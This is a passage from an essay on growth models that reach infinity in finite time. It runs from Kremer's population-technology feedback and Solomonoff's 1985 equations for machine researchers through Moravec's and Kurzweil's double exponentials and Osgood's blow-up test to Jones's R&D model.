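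The immediate cause of the slowdown is that people had fewer children. According to Hart, women had an average of five children in 1960 and have 2.2 now, and annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. The 1960 authors had asked for this halving of the birth rate and expected it to stop growth. The population still grows by about 8 per thousand a year, so deaths must be only about 8 per thousand. People live longer, so a birth rate that would have held the population steady in 1960 no longer does. The authors had warned that a delay would make the task harder.

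Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation does omit this possibility, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, which ends by urging people to have fewer children and makes its forecast explicitly conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the forecast's failure to the equation's lack of a resource limit. This seems less likely to be the main reason, because birth rates fell while food production more than kept up with the population.

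### Kremer's two-way feedback

The 1960 equation has a single variable, so it can't distinguish a failure of technology from a change in family size. The economist Michael Kremer published a model that separates them in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change*. In his model, more people produce more ideas, which improve technology. Better technology produces more output, and more output supports more people.

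In the form that Sandberg gives, L is the population, A is the level of technology, and output is

Y = Y0(AL)^(1−α)

where Y0 is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Because of α, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output, as one would expect when they share a fixed amount of land. Output per person is then Y0A^(1−α)L^(−α), which rises with technology and falls with population.

Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that output per person stays at a subsistence level. If people have more than they need, the population grows until the surplus is gone. With output per person fixed, L^α must be proportional to A^(1−α), which means that

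growth rate of L = ((1 − α)/α) × growth rate of A

If α is 1/3, for example, technology that is 1% better supports 2% more people. For technology itself, Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something and that new inventions build on old ones:

dA/dt = BLA

Here B is a constant that stands for inventiveness. Dividing by A shows that technology's growth rate is BL, twice as high with twice as many people. Substituting this into the growth rate of L and multiplying by L gives

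dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α]L^2

This is the hyperbolic equation with p = 2, close to the 1960 paper's fitted value of 2.01. If the population were fixed, dA/dt = BLA would give exponential growth. The singularity arises because better technology adds inventors, who in turn speed up technology.

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. The growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population for most of that time, until population growth slowed in recent decades. The early figures are informed guesses, so they cannot give a very precise value for the exponent.

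Kremer's other test compares populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them. Kremer found this pattern. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and by far the densest population, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania had simpler technology than mainland Australia, and on tiny Flinders Island the people had died out.

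This is good evidence that population helps technology, although there are only five cases and the regions differed in their crops and animals. It is much weaker evidence for a singularity, because the regions would rank the same way if doubling the population raised technology's growth rate by only a tenth, or if ideas became harder to find as technology improved, which later growth models allow for.

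The model also helps explain why the forecast failed. People kept inventing and output kept rising, but higher output no longer led to more births. People became richer and had fewer children, rather than having more until incomes fell back to subsistence. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of the model, in which population growth falls once incomes are high enough. If population then settles at a constant L, technology grows at a constant rate, BL, and the singularity disappears, even though each inventor is as productive as before. A hyperbola can therefore fit two millennia to within 7% and then fail within a few decades because one part of the feedback stops working.

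According to Sandberg, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen interprets the change differently. He thinks parents have shifted from raising many children to investing more in each, so technology now matters more to the feedback than the number of people does. Better education surely replaces some of the missing inventors. But to preserve the singularity, it would have to replace ever larger numbers of them, and the years a person can spend in school are limited.

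### Exponential modes and random shocks

World output rises with income as well as population, so it did not have to slow down when births did. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a few successive exponentials describe output better than a hyperbola. In his account, output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, about every 1,000 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry.

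No mode in this sequence has a singularity. The growth rate jumps when a new way of life takes over and is otherwise constant. Over a long enough period, this pattern resembles a hyperbola because each mode grows faster than the last. A hyperbola implies that growth should be speeding up now, whereas Hanson's account implies a steady rate until the next jump. Nobody can predict the date of that jump from the current curve. If it were as large as the earlier two, it would shorten the doubling time from fifteen years to between three weeks and three months.

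Hanson's description fits recent decades better than the hyperbola does. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and has lately grown by about 3%, while a hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise. But his description has an advantage in fitting the whole of history, because each mode adds its own growth rate and starting size, while the 1960 hyperbola has only three constants. It is also hard to say from only two transitions whether a third will come.

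Roodman's 2020 model of world output keeps a single equation but adds random shocks. A least-squares fit like the one from 1960 treats deviations from the curve as independent, even though a plague that kills a third of the population also leaves fewer parents and inventors for the next century. In Roodman's model, shocks arrive continually, and growth resumes from whatever level of output they leave. A bad century can therefore delay the explosion without counting as evidence against the equation. The model produces a range of possible futures, and the median date of the singularity is 2047.

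This range treats uncertainty better than the ± 5.50 years of 1960, but it also covers only shocks to a process that obeys the equation. In the case of population, the process itself changed, and the same may be happening with output. The median curve implies growth of 8% to 9% a year in 2026, nearly three times the actual rate. A model with random shocks can allow for a shortfall like this for a while. Roodman also showed that if production uses up natural resources, the same kind of feedback can end in collapse instead of an explosion.

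The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, says the singularity was cancelled when population growth slowed. Industry partly made up for the missing people with machines, but output still turned into researchers more slowly. He suggests that AI could revive the feedback by letting money buy computers that do research, so growth would no longer depend on how many children people want.

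## Solomonoff's 1985 model of machines that cheapen computing

Ray Solomonoff had already written equations for this kind of feedback in 1985. Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American researcher who took part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. He is best known for a theory of prediction that gives more weight to simpler explanations. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), a five-page article in a management journal, he supposed that people could buy machines able to do computer science. These machines would help make computing cheaper, so the same money would buy more of them. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls this arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity. The 1960 population equation is older but does not include machines.

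### From one machine to ten thousand

Solomonoff divided the history of AI into lettered milestones. A was the Dartmouth workshop, B would be a general theory of problem solving, C a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and D a computer that could read almost any English text and absorb most of it. His equations concern the last three:

- Milestone E is a machine with a general problem-solving capacity near a human's, in the fields its builders designed it for.
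- Milestone F is a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community.
- Milestone G is a machine with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff thought milestone B was the bottleneck and could be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away. C and D might follow within five or ten years, and E a few years later. Getting from E to F shouldn't take much more than ten years, because it would require only copying. Training the first machine would be very expensive, but its memory could be copied into a second machine quickly and at little cost. He estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for progress in computer science, so ten thousand copies of the first machine would roughly match them.

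The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff argued that once the artificial community was as large as the human one, the cost would halve every two years.

### The two equations

Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, in units that make the human community equal to 1. The number of people stays constant, as Sandberg notes, so anything above 1 consists of machines. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. The first equation describes the purchases:

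dc/dt = Rx

The second describes what the researchers achieve:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The rate of change of ln x is the growth rate of x, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of computing power per dollar. Kremer's equation for technology has the same form, but it includes only people, whereas Solomonoff's includes people and machines. Solomonoff's A is a constant, while Kremer's A is the level of technology. Solomonoff chose A so that the human community alone, with c = 1, would double x every four years. Growth at a constant rate A doubles x in (ln 2)/A years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

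Neither equation gives an infinity by itself. If R is 0, nobody buys any machines, c stays at 1, and x grows at the constant rate A, which is the ordinary exponential fall in cost. If A is 0 instead, computing never gets cheaper, x stays at 1, and steady spending adds the same number of machines every year, so c rises linearly.

To combine them, write v for dc/dt, the speed at which the community grows. The first equation makes v equal to Rx. Since R is constant, v has the same growth rate as x, which is Ac. Its rate of change is therefore its growth rate times its level:

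dv/dt = Ac × v = Ac × dc/dt

The right side is also the rate of change of Ac^2/2, because c^2 changes at the rate 2c × dc/dt. Two quantities that always change at the same rate differ by a constant, so

v = Ac^2/2 + constant

At the start c is 1 and x is 1, so v is R, and the constant must be R − A/2. This gives Solomonoff's equation:

dc/dt = A(c^2 − 1)/2 + R

As c grows, the squared term outweighs the others, and the equation approaches dc/dt = (A/2)c^2, which is hyperbolic growth with a returns exponent of 2. Spending on machine researchers therefore makes c reach infinity at a finite date, whereas the cost of computing would otherwise fall exponentially.

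The exponent of 2 comes from two assumptions of proportionality, and the singularity remains if one of them is weaker. If researchers get in one another's way, so that the growth rate of x rises only with the square root of c, the same derivation gives an exponent of 1.5, which is still above 1.

### The date of infinity

At a given size c, the community takes a time of dc divided by its speed to grow by a small amount dc. Adding up these times from c = 1 to infinity gives the date T:

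T = ∫ dc/[A(c^2 − 1)/2 + R], from 1 to ∞

When R is above A/2 (about 0.087), this comes to T = (2/A) × arctan(s)/s, where s = √(2R/A − 1). For smaller R, a logarithm replaces the arctangent. The table compares the results with the dates Solomonoff printed.

| R | Solomonoff's T, years | T from the integral, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Solomonoff's dates are all about a tenth of a year late, perhaps because he computed them in small steps. The difference doesn't affect his argument.

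Solomonoff estimated the costs for the middle row in dollars. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years, and he started the equation at that point. Spending $10 million a year would then make R equal to 0.1, and the equation would reach infinity about 11 years later. The start would fall in 2025 and the infinity in 2036, provided that somebody had by then worked out how to build the machines.

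A smaller budget delays the infinity surprisingly little. Spending a tenth as much means it arrives after 21 years instead of 11. The delay for each further tenfold cut approaches 13 years, the time the human community alone needs to make computing ten times cheaper. Someone who spent one dollar a year would still reach infinity in about a century. For most of that century the machines would contribute almost nothing, and the buyer would be waiting for people to bring the price down. The conclusion therefore depends much more on the assumption about falling costs than on the amount spent.

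Solomonoff's cost figures may have been far off, although the errors partly cancel. In Hall's data, the cost of computing fell by a factor of 152,000 between 1985 and 2011, halving about every 18 months rather than every four years as Solomonoff assumed. But Hall put the price of human-level hardware at $1 million in 2013, which implies more than $150 billion in 1985, compared with Solomonoff's $10 million. The two are fairly close for the mid-2020s, at about $10,000 per machine in 2025 on Solomonoff's figures and $1,000 in 2026 on Hall's curve. The faster halving matters more after the start, where it would shorten the 11 years to 5.6.

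### The series that adds up to four years

Most later writers tell a simpler version. Suppose that human-level researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that these researchers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. After two years they run twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on:

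2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The speed is 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. These points lie on the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/4), where t is the time in years. The researchers get faster machines only at the end of each round. If every small gain in speed helped them immediately, the speed would become infinite after 2.9 years instead of four.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named this the "speed explosion" and credited it to Solomonoff. Ord also presents the series as Solomonoff's. This gives Solomonoff slightly too much credit, because his article contains only the first step, the fall in the halving time from four years to two, and he attributes that fall to more researchers rather than faster ones. Chalmers mentions this mechanism in a footnote and calls it a "population explosion". With Solomonoff's four-year halving, the series would add up to eight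 years.

The version that Chalmers quoted is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who published it in 1996 in *Staring into the Singularity*. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), where the argument appears as "Solomonoff's law", quotes it at greater length. In the longer quotation, Yudkowsky began with speed doubling every two years, changed this to "every two years of work", and then to "every two subjective years of work". The first statement describes a trend. The second implies that the trend came from researchers' labour and not from, say, the time it takes to build factories. The third adds that a researcher who thinks twice as fast gets twice as much done in a year, even if the experiments run no faster. Speed reaches infinity in finite time only if both additions are true, and the trend does not directly support either of them.

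Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends. In his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that giving engineers at the chip maker Intel much older or much newer computers would change the doubling time of eighteen months by about a month in either direction. This seems right for people who use computers as tools, because they still think at the same speed. The guess is weaker evidence about researchers who run on the chips, but it suggests that much of the feedback would begin only when machines could do the thinking as well.

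Chalmers also combined the speed explosion with Good's argument. If each machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent in two subjective years, then infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level. The finite date for Good's sequence of better machines comes entirely from the speed of the hardware, because the gains in intelligence do not shorten the time between generations.

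### How far Solomonoff trusted the equation

Solomonoff wrote that when infinities like this one occur in science, they usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and he did not expect an infinite number of researchers. He considered the continued exponential fall in cost critical. That fall had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale integration. He saw enough new technologies coming to reduce the cost by several more factors of ten, but admitted that expecting further reductions relied only on faith based on past performance.

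Solomonoff therefore made a smaller claim, writing that "Infinity is a bit high" but that it seemed very likely the community could grow by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years, which would be Milestone G. To illustrate this, he listed the main inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, fission power and large digital computers, and imagined people having to absorb them all in one year.

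The next table follows his equation with R = 0.1 to see what this smaller claim requires.

| Year | Community (people alone = 1) | Computing per dollar | Time for cost to halve | Computing per dollar with no machine researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 years | 2.4 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 13 | 1 year | 4 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 116 | 4 months | 5.7 |
| 10.88 | 100 | 8,660 | 2 weeks | 6.6 |
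| 11.0 | infinite | infinite | zero | 6.7 |

The community reaches 100 only six weeks before the infinity. By then computing is almost 9,000 times cheaper than at the start, and its cost has fallen about 75-fold in the last ten and a half months. So the claim that the community grows a hundredfold within 11 years depends on the equation holding almost until the infinity, including the period when Solomonoff expected it to fail.

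A slightly later date is much easier to defend. If the cost of computing can halve at most once a year, growth eventually becomes exponential and no longer reaches infinity in finite time. The community still reaches 100 in less than 14 years, about three years later for Milestone G than without the limit, and computing needs to become only about 680 times cheaper.

When it was too late to change the article, Solomonoff thought he might have underestimated the cost of human-level hardware by a factor of 3 to 10, which at his rate of progress would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. He also thought he might have overestimated the hardware needed to match the scientific community, by at least as much. Two scientists communicate through speech, which carries little information, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid, detailed access to each other. He therefore expected a machine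 with n times the capacity to have much more than n times the productivity. He gave no measurements to support this, remarking only that two experts are better in the same head than in the same room. If he was right, the returns exponent for hardware would be above 2.

### What the equations take for granted

The second equation assumes that a constant number of researchers can keep halving the cost of computing at regular intervals forever. Ord objects that Moore's law, the long trend of exponentially improving chips, has needed growing amounts of labour and capital, partly because ideas become harder to find. Solomonoff attributed the four-year halving to a fixed effort, although the effort behind it was growing.

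Hall reads the record more favourably. He found that the US semiconductor industry's output and research spending were roughly steady for about 15 years, and that the number of its non-production workers fell from 93,000 in 1997 to 62,000 in 2007. Over the same years, computing power per dollar grew faster than exponentially. He suggests that design software made up for the lost workers, which would be an early instance of Solomonoff's feedback. However, Hall notes that the industry expanded considerably in Asia. Chip makers buy equipment and learn from one another across borders, so figures for one country cannot establish that the total effort was constant.

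The equations also treat machine labour as a full replacement for human labour, since c is the sum of the two. If only people can do a tenth of the research, and the number of people stays the same, adding machines can make the research at most ten times as fast. The cost of computing would then halve about every five months, which is very fast, but this exponential growth in computing power per dollar would not reach infinity in finite time.

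Finally, the equations assume that only research takes time. A discovery immediately lowers the price of computing, and money immediately buys working researchers. Hall points out that most of the steps are physical, from building the equipment that makes chips to transporting raw materials and finished machines, and that any of them would become a bottleneck if the rest sped up. By year 10 in the table, manufacturers would have to put a new generation of hardware, twice as economical as the last, into use every four months, and ten months later, every two weeks.

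Hall adds that if every round costs the same amount, infinitely many rounds use infinite resources in a finite time. This is a good objection to the four-year series if the researchers need a full set of new computers for each doubling. It applies less well to Solomonoff's own equations, in which spending is fixed per year and totals only $110 million over the 11 years. He avoided infinite spending by letting computing power per dollar become infinite.

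## Faster than exponential without reaching infinity, 1993 to 2003

Solomonoff's equation reaches infinity in finite time because the later doublings each take about half as long as the one before. Doublings can also keep getting shorter forever while their total time grows without limit. The best-known description of runaway machine intelligence is compatible with either pattern. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, presented it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will probably involve "the creation of still more intelligent entities -- on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge said he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030.

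Vinge gave no equation, and his wording suggests different kinds of growth. A "still-shorter time scale" suggests growth faster than exponential. In the next paragraph he called the change "an exponential runaway", which read literally means a fixed doubling time. To a mathematician, "singularity" suggests infinity, but Vinge used it for a point where "our models must be discarded". *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010) reproduces an interview from about 1995 in which Kelly described a singularity to Vinge as the point where a function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge replied that he used the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", which does not require anything to become infinite.

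Suppose that the first doubling of machine intelligence takes a year. If every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If instead the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the doubling time still shrinks towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. (The third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and every later block twice as long as the one before.) About 12,000 doublings fit into the first ten years, which is a large but finite number. Vinge's sentence fits both cases. Sandberg accordingly suggests modelling Vinge's idea as exponential progress in which new technology shortens the doubling time, and remarks that whether this produces a singularity "depends on the exact functional form".

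### Moravec's first attempt

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried several forms of the growth equation. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and first assumed that V = e^W, so that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed. For instance, a better sorting algorithm might halve the work and a better chip design might double the computation that the same number of gates can do, which together would make the computer four times as fast.

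If a fixed number of people add to knowledge W at a steady pace, then W = t and computer speed V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential progress. If computers do all the work and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = V. Since V = e^W, it follows that dV/dt = V · dW/dt = V^2, which gives the hyperbola again.

Moravec thought it most realistic to combine the two, with people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them:

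dW/dt = 1 + V

The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), with the singularity at t = 0. Long before then, V is almost exactly e^t, as if people were working alone. Computers contribute as much as people when V is 1, which happens 0.693 time units before the singularity, exactly one doubling time of the earlier exponential. If computers had been doubling in speed every 18 months, the singularity would come 18 months after their contribution matched that of people.

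Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation to search. He weakened the formula, but the singularity was hard to remove. With computers doing all the work and W starting at 0, W reaches infinity after 1 time unit. Replacing W in the exponent with its square root delays this to 2 units, and using the fourth root delays it to 24.

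The growth became exponential only with V = W. The singularity returned with V = W^2, which he justified by assuming that the number of computers and the power of each both rise in proportion to knowledge. He could not solve the cases in between, and guessed that just before a singularity appears "you get non-computably rapid growth".

### Between x and x^2

By 2003 Moravec had solved them, using the mathematical software Maple. Since every power of x above 1 gives a singularity, with x^((n+1)/n) reaching infinity at t = n, he had to use something that rises more slowly than any power, and he chose the logarithm:

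dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)

The growth rate is now 1 + ln x. It rises without limit, but multiplying the level by a thousand only adds 6.9 to it. To solve the equation, call the growth rate u. The rate of change of ln x is the growth rate of x, so u changes at the rate u:

du/dt = u

Thus u is e^t if x starts at 1. Since ln x is u − 1, the level is

x = exp(e^t − 1)

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. It is finite at every t because e^t is. If the logarithmic factor is squared, so that dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)^2, the same steps give du/dt = u^2, where u is still 1 + ln x. Then u is 1/(1 − t), and

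x = exp(t/(1 − t))

which reaches infinity at t = 1. Squaring only the logarithm, as in x(1 + (ln x)^2), gives exp(tan t), with a singularity at t = π/2, or about 1.57. A smaller power of the factor 1 + ln x postpones infinity but does not prevent it. With the power (n+1)/n it arrives at t = n, as it does for x itself.

The threshold at exponent 1 therefore also applies to the logarithmic factor, and Moravec found that it recurs with each added logarithm. Multiplying x(1 + ln x) by 1 + ln(1 + ln x) produces a triple exponential with no singularity, but raising that last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. Another layer gives a quadruple exponential, and the sequence continues indefinitely. Moravec wondered about its limit, which would be a function "barely faster than linear" yet only infinitesimally away from a singularity.

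### Adding up the time to climb

All these results follow from one test. Suppose that dx/dt = f(x), where f is positive at every level from the start upwards. At level x the quantity rises at speed f(x), so it needs a time of dx/f(x) to climb a small step dx. The total time to climb through all levels is the sum of these times:

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from the starting level to infinity

The level reaches infinity at time T if T is finite, and never reaches it if the integral grows without limit. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits the test to the mathematician W. F. Osgood, who established it in 1898, and *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) states it in the same form. Ord applied it to AI in 2026 under the name "blow-up condition".

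Starting from level 1, the time needed to reach a level X is

- ln X for f(x) = x;
- ln(1 + ln X) for f(x) = x(1 + ln x);
- 1 − 1/X for f(x) = x^2.

As X rises, the first two times increase without limit, the second extremely slowly, while the third never exceeds 1. Ord uses x ln x without the added 1, which also gives a double exponential, provided that the level starts above 1. (At exactly 1 the logarithm is zero and nothing grows.)

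All three curves in the next table start at level 1 with a growth rate of 1, or 100% per unit of time.

| Level | Time, dx/dt = x | Time, dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) | Time, dx/dt = x^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.19 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.07 | 0.999 |
| A million | 13.8 | 2.70 | 0.999999 |
| A trillion | 27.6 | 3.35 | 0.999999999999 |
| 10^100 | 230 | 5.44 | just under 1 |
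| Infinity | never | never | 1 |

If the unit of time is a year, the double exponential takes 2.7 years to reach a million and about eight more months to reach a trillion. The hyperbola passes a million when 32 seconds of the first year remain, and a trillion when 32 millionths of a second remain.

Early on, the double exponential is much closer to the hyperbola than to the exponential. After three months its level is 1.328, compared with 1.333 for the hyperbola and 1.284 for the exponential. Because the double exponential and the hyperbola still differ by less than half a percent, someone who saw that exponential growth no longer fitted could easily conclude that a singularity was coming.

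A curve with a singularity can also grow more slowly, over the range that matters, than one without. The solution of dx/dt = x^1.001 reaches infinity at t = 1,000, but at t = 9.1 it has reached only about 9,300, while the double exponential, which has no singularity, is near 10^3,889. x^1.001 exceeds the double exponential's growth rate, x(1 + ln x), only when x is above about 10^3,960. No physical quantity could get that large, so for any practical purpose the double exponential is the more explosive of the two.

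Economists have separate names for the two kinds of growth, but Ord complains that recent models of AI research do not distinguish them, because the models include only powers of the level.

### Kurzweil's case for the double exponential

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thought growth without a mathematical singularity was more plausible, though he did much to popularise the word. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called the Singularity a "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" and wrote that growth rates in it "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that this measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

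To explain this, he used Moravec's letters, V for computing power per unit cost and W for knowledge of how to build computers. If V is proportional to W, and W rises at a rate proportional to V, the result is a plain exponential with a fixed doubling time. Kurzweil therefore added N, the amount spent on computing, and let it grow exponentially on its own:

dW/dt = cNW

The growth rate of W is cN, where N is spending. N grows exponentially, so W is a double exponential, which is finite on every date because N is. The solution Kurzweil published in 2001 simplifies to the exponential of t^2, whose growth rate rises only linearly. He gave the correct solution in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

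Sandberg asks why N should grow with time rather than with knowledge. If better technology enriches the economy, some of the extra wealth will go into computing, and he argues that any such feedback would restore the singularity. Kurzweil includes this feedback when he describes his law, saying that people devote more resources to improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. W stays finite because his equation omits the feedback. Sandberg's claim that any feedback would suffice is slightly too strong. The singularity returns if N rises as any positive power of W, but if N rises only with the logarithm of W, the result is a double exponential.

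The model also fits Kurzweil's figures poorly. The doubling time fell from three years to one, so the growth rate tripled, and N should have tripled too. Spending on computing rose far more than that over the twentieth century, and the 2005 appendix puts it at about a trillion dollars a year. Each dollar's worth of computing must therefore have contributed less to the growth rate over time, which the equation does not allow for.

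Extending the curve is also risky. Kurzweil's formula, fitted to the twentieth-century data, implies that computing power per dollar rose about 2.3 million-fold between 1985 and 2011. Hall's data show a 152,000-fold rise over the same years. Kurzweil and Hall may not have measured quite the same thing, but a fifteenfold gap suggests that the acceleration was weaker than the formula implies.

In 2003 Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed the equations in an exchange that Sandberg and Ord both quote. Kurzweil found it hard to justify theoretically a rate of increase equal to knowledge raised to a power greater than 1. He proposed n log n instead, by analogy with the value of a network of n users. He argued that if the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable. He therefore took the value per user to be proportional to log n, which makes the total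 value proportional to n log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n^2, which the 2005 appendix calls overstated.

The argument makes it plausible that doubling a network less than doubles its value to each user. It does not show that this value grows as the logarithm of n, because the square root of n has the same property and would give a total of n^1.5. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to that total, it would reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil also moves from the value of a network to the speed at which knowledge grows, and these need not be proportional.

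Ord offers a version closer to AI research. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose that each one's contribution to increasing A is proportional to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Then dA/dt is proportional to A log A. Ord finds this plausible, since the two factors have different origins, but he warns that duplicated work or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily change the equation. If either reduced the factor A to A^0.9, growth would eventually be slower than exponential, because the logarithm rises too slowly to compensate.

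Kurzweil's other argument was that the world is finite. According to Ord, Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. This is a good reason to doubt that a hyperbola holds all the way to its singularity, but the double exponential outgrows a finite world almost as soon. Sandberg gives about 10^43 bits as the most information that physics allows in a system of one kilogram and one metre. Starting from a single bit with a growth rate of 1, the double exponential passes that figure at t = 4.6. Both equations would have to fail at some finite level, so the finiteness of the world does not show which of them describes the growth before then.

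### Why a finite record cannot settle it

The integral in the blow-up condition runs over every level up to infinity, but any measurement covers a limited range. A quantity spends a finite time in that range whatever its equation, so whether it reaches infinity in finite time depends entirely on the levels above the range. An earlier example showed that a hyperbola loses its singularity if the growth rate stops rising at some level. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially from 1, at a rate of 1 per year, until it reaches a trillion, and its growth rate then rises in proportion to its level. Its exponential growth lasts 27.6 years, and it reaches infinity one year later.

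Slower growth at some levels can also offset faster growth at others, so that two different equations reach infinity at the same time. Starting from level 1, dx/dt = x^2 and dx/dt = x(1 + ln x)^2 both reach infinity at t = 1. The second grows faster up to a level of about 12 and slower above it. Its growth is much less concentrated at the end. It passes a million with almost 7% of the time left, whereas the first passes a million with a millionth of the time left.

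Kurzweil's three doubling times are too imprecise to show whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Treating each as the value for the middle of its period gives three years in 1930, two in 1958 and one in 2000. If the doubling time falls by the same percentage every year, it is 1.9 years in 1958 and never reaches zero. This is the double exponential Kurzweil preferred. If the doubling time falls in a straight line instead, it is 2.2 years in 1958 and reaches zero in 2035. This curve belongs to the power-law family, with a returns exponent of about 1.04, and has a singularity. Kurzweil's figure of two years for 1958 is rounded, so it fits both curves.

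Measuring the returns exponent directly, as the percentage by which the rate of change rises when the level rises by 1%, does not solve this problem. For x^2 the exponent is 2 at every level. For x(1 + ln x) it is 1 + 1/(1 + ln x), which is also 2 at level 1 but falls to 1.30 at level 10, 1.07 at a million and 1.03 at a trillion. It stays above 1 at every measurable level, yet there is no singularity. Ord therefore treats a measured exponent above 1 as only limited evidence for a singularity, and recommends also checking how the exponent has been changing. In this example, the fall towards 1 would be a sign that there may be no singularity, although a measurement would have to be very precise to distinguish 1.03 from a constant 1.04.

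Rising growth rates are even weaker evidence. Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. The growth rate rises without limit, but the level at the end of any month is finite because it is the product of finitely many finite factors. Ord's continuous version, e^(0.05t^2) with t in months, passes a million after about 17 months and a trillion after about 24, but never reaches infinity. A hyperbola that starts growing at 10% a month accelerates more slowly at first but becomes infinite after ten months.

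## What economists' growth models add, 1995 to 2021

Economists in the early 1990s needed to explain why growth had not sped up during the twentieth century, unlike Moravec and Kurzweil, who wanted to explain accelerating growth. In the economists' leading models, as in Kremer's, technology's growth rate was proportional to the number of researchers, so a growing population should have made growth accelerate throughout the century. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones proposed a modified equation that fits the record. Later writers on AI have reused it, treating AI systems as the researchers.

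### Researchers and ideas

Ord writes Jones's equation as

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which one can picture as a stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

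growth rate of A = δL^λ/A^β

Ideas can become harder to find in this sense even if old ideas help researchers. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher's yearly addition to the stock of ideas rises as the stock grows, but falls as a percentage of the stock. When β is above 1, the yearly addition itself falls.

If λ = 0.5, β = 1 and δ = 0.02, and L and A are scaled to start at 1, technology initially grows at 2% a year. Doubling the number of researchers would multiply that rate by √2, to 2.8%, while doubling the stock of ideas would halve it to 1%. Keeping growth at 2% after the stock of ideas has doubled therefore takes four times as many researchers.

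If the number of researchers stays fixed, the equation belongs to the power-law family, with a returns exponent of 1 − β. This exponent is below 1 for every positive β, so growth is slower than exponential. In the example the exponent is 0, so technology rises in a straight line, reaching 2 after 50 years and 3 after 100. Exponential growth that also began at 2% a year would have reached 2.7 after 50 years and 7.4 after 100.

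Now let the number of researchers grow at a constant rate n, and call technology's growth rate g. In the formula for g, the numerator grows at the rate λn and the denominator at the rate βg, so g itself grows at the rate

λn − βg

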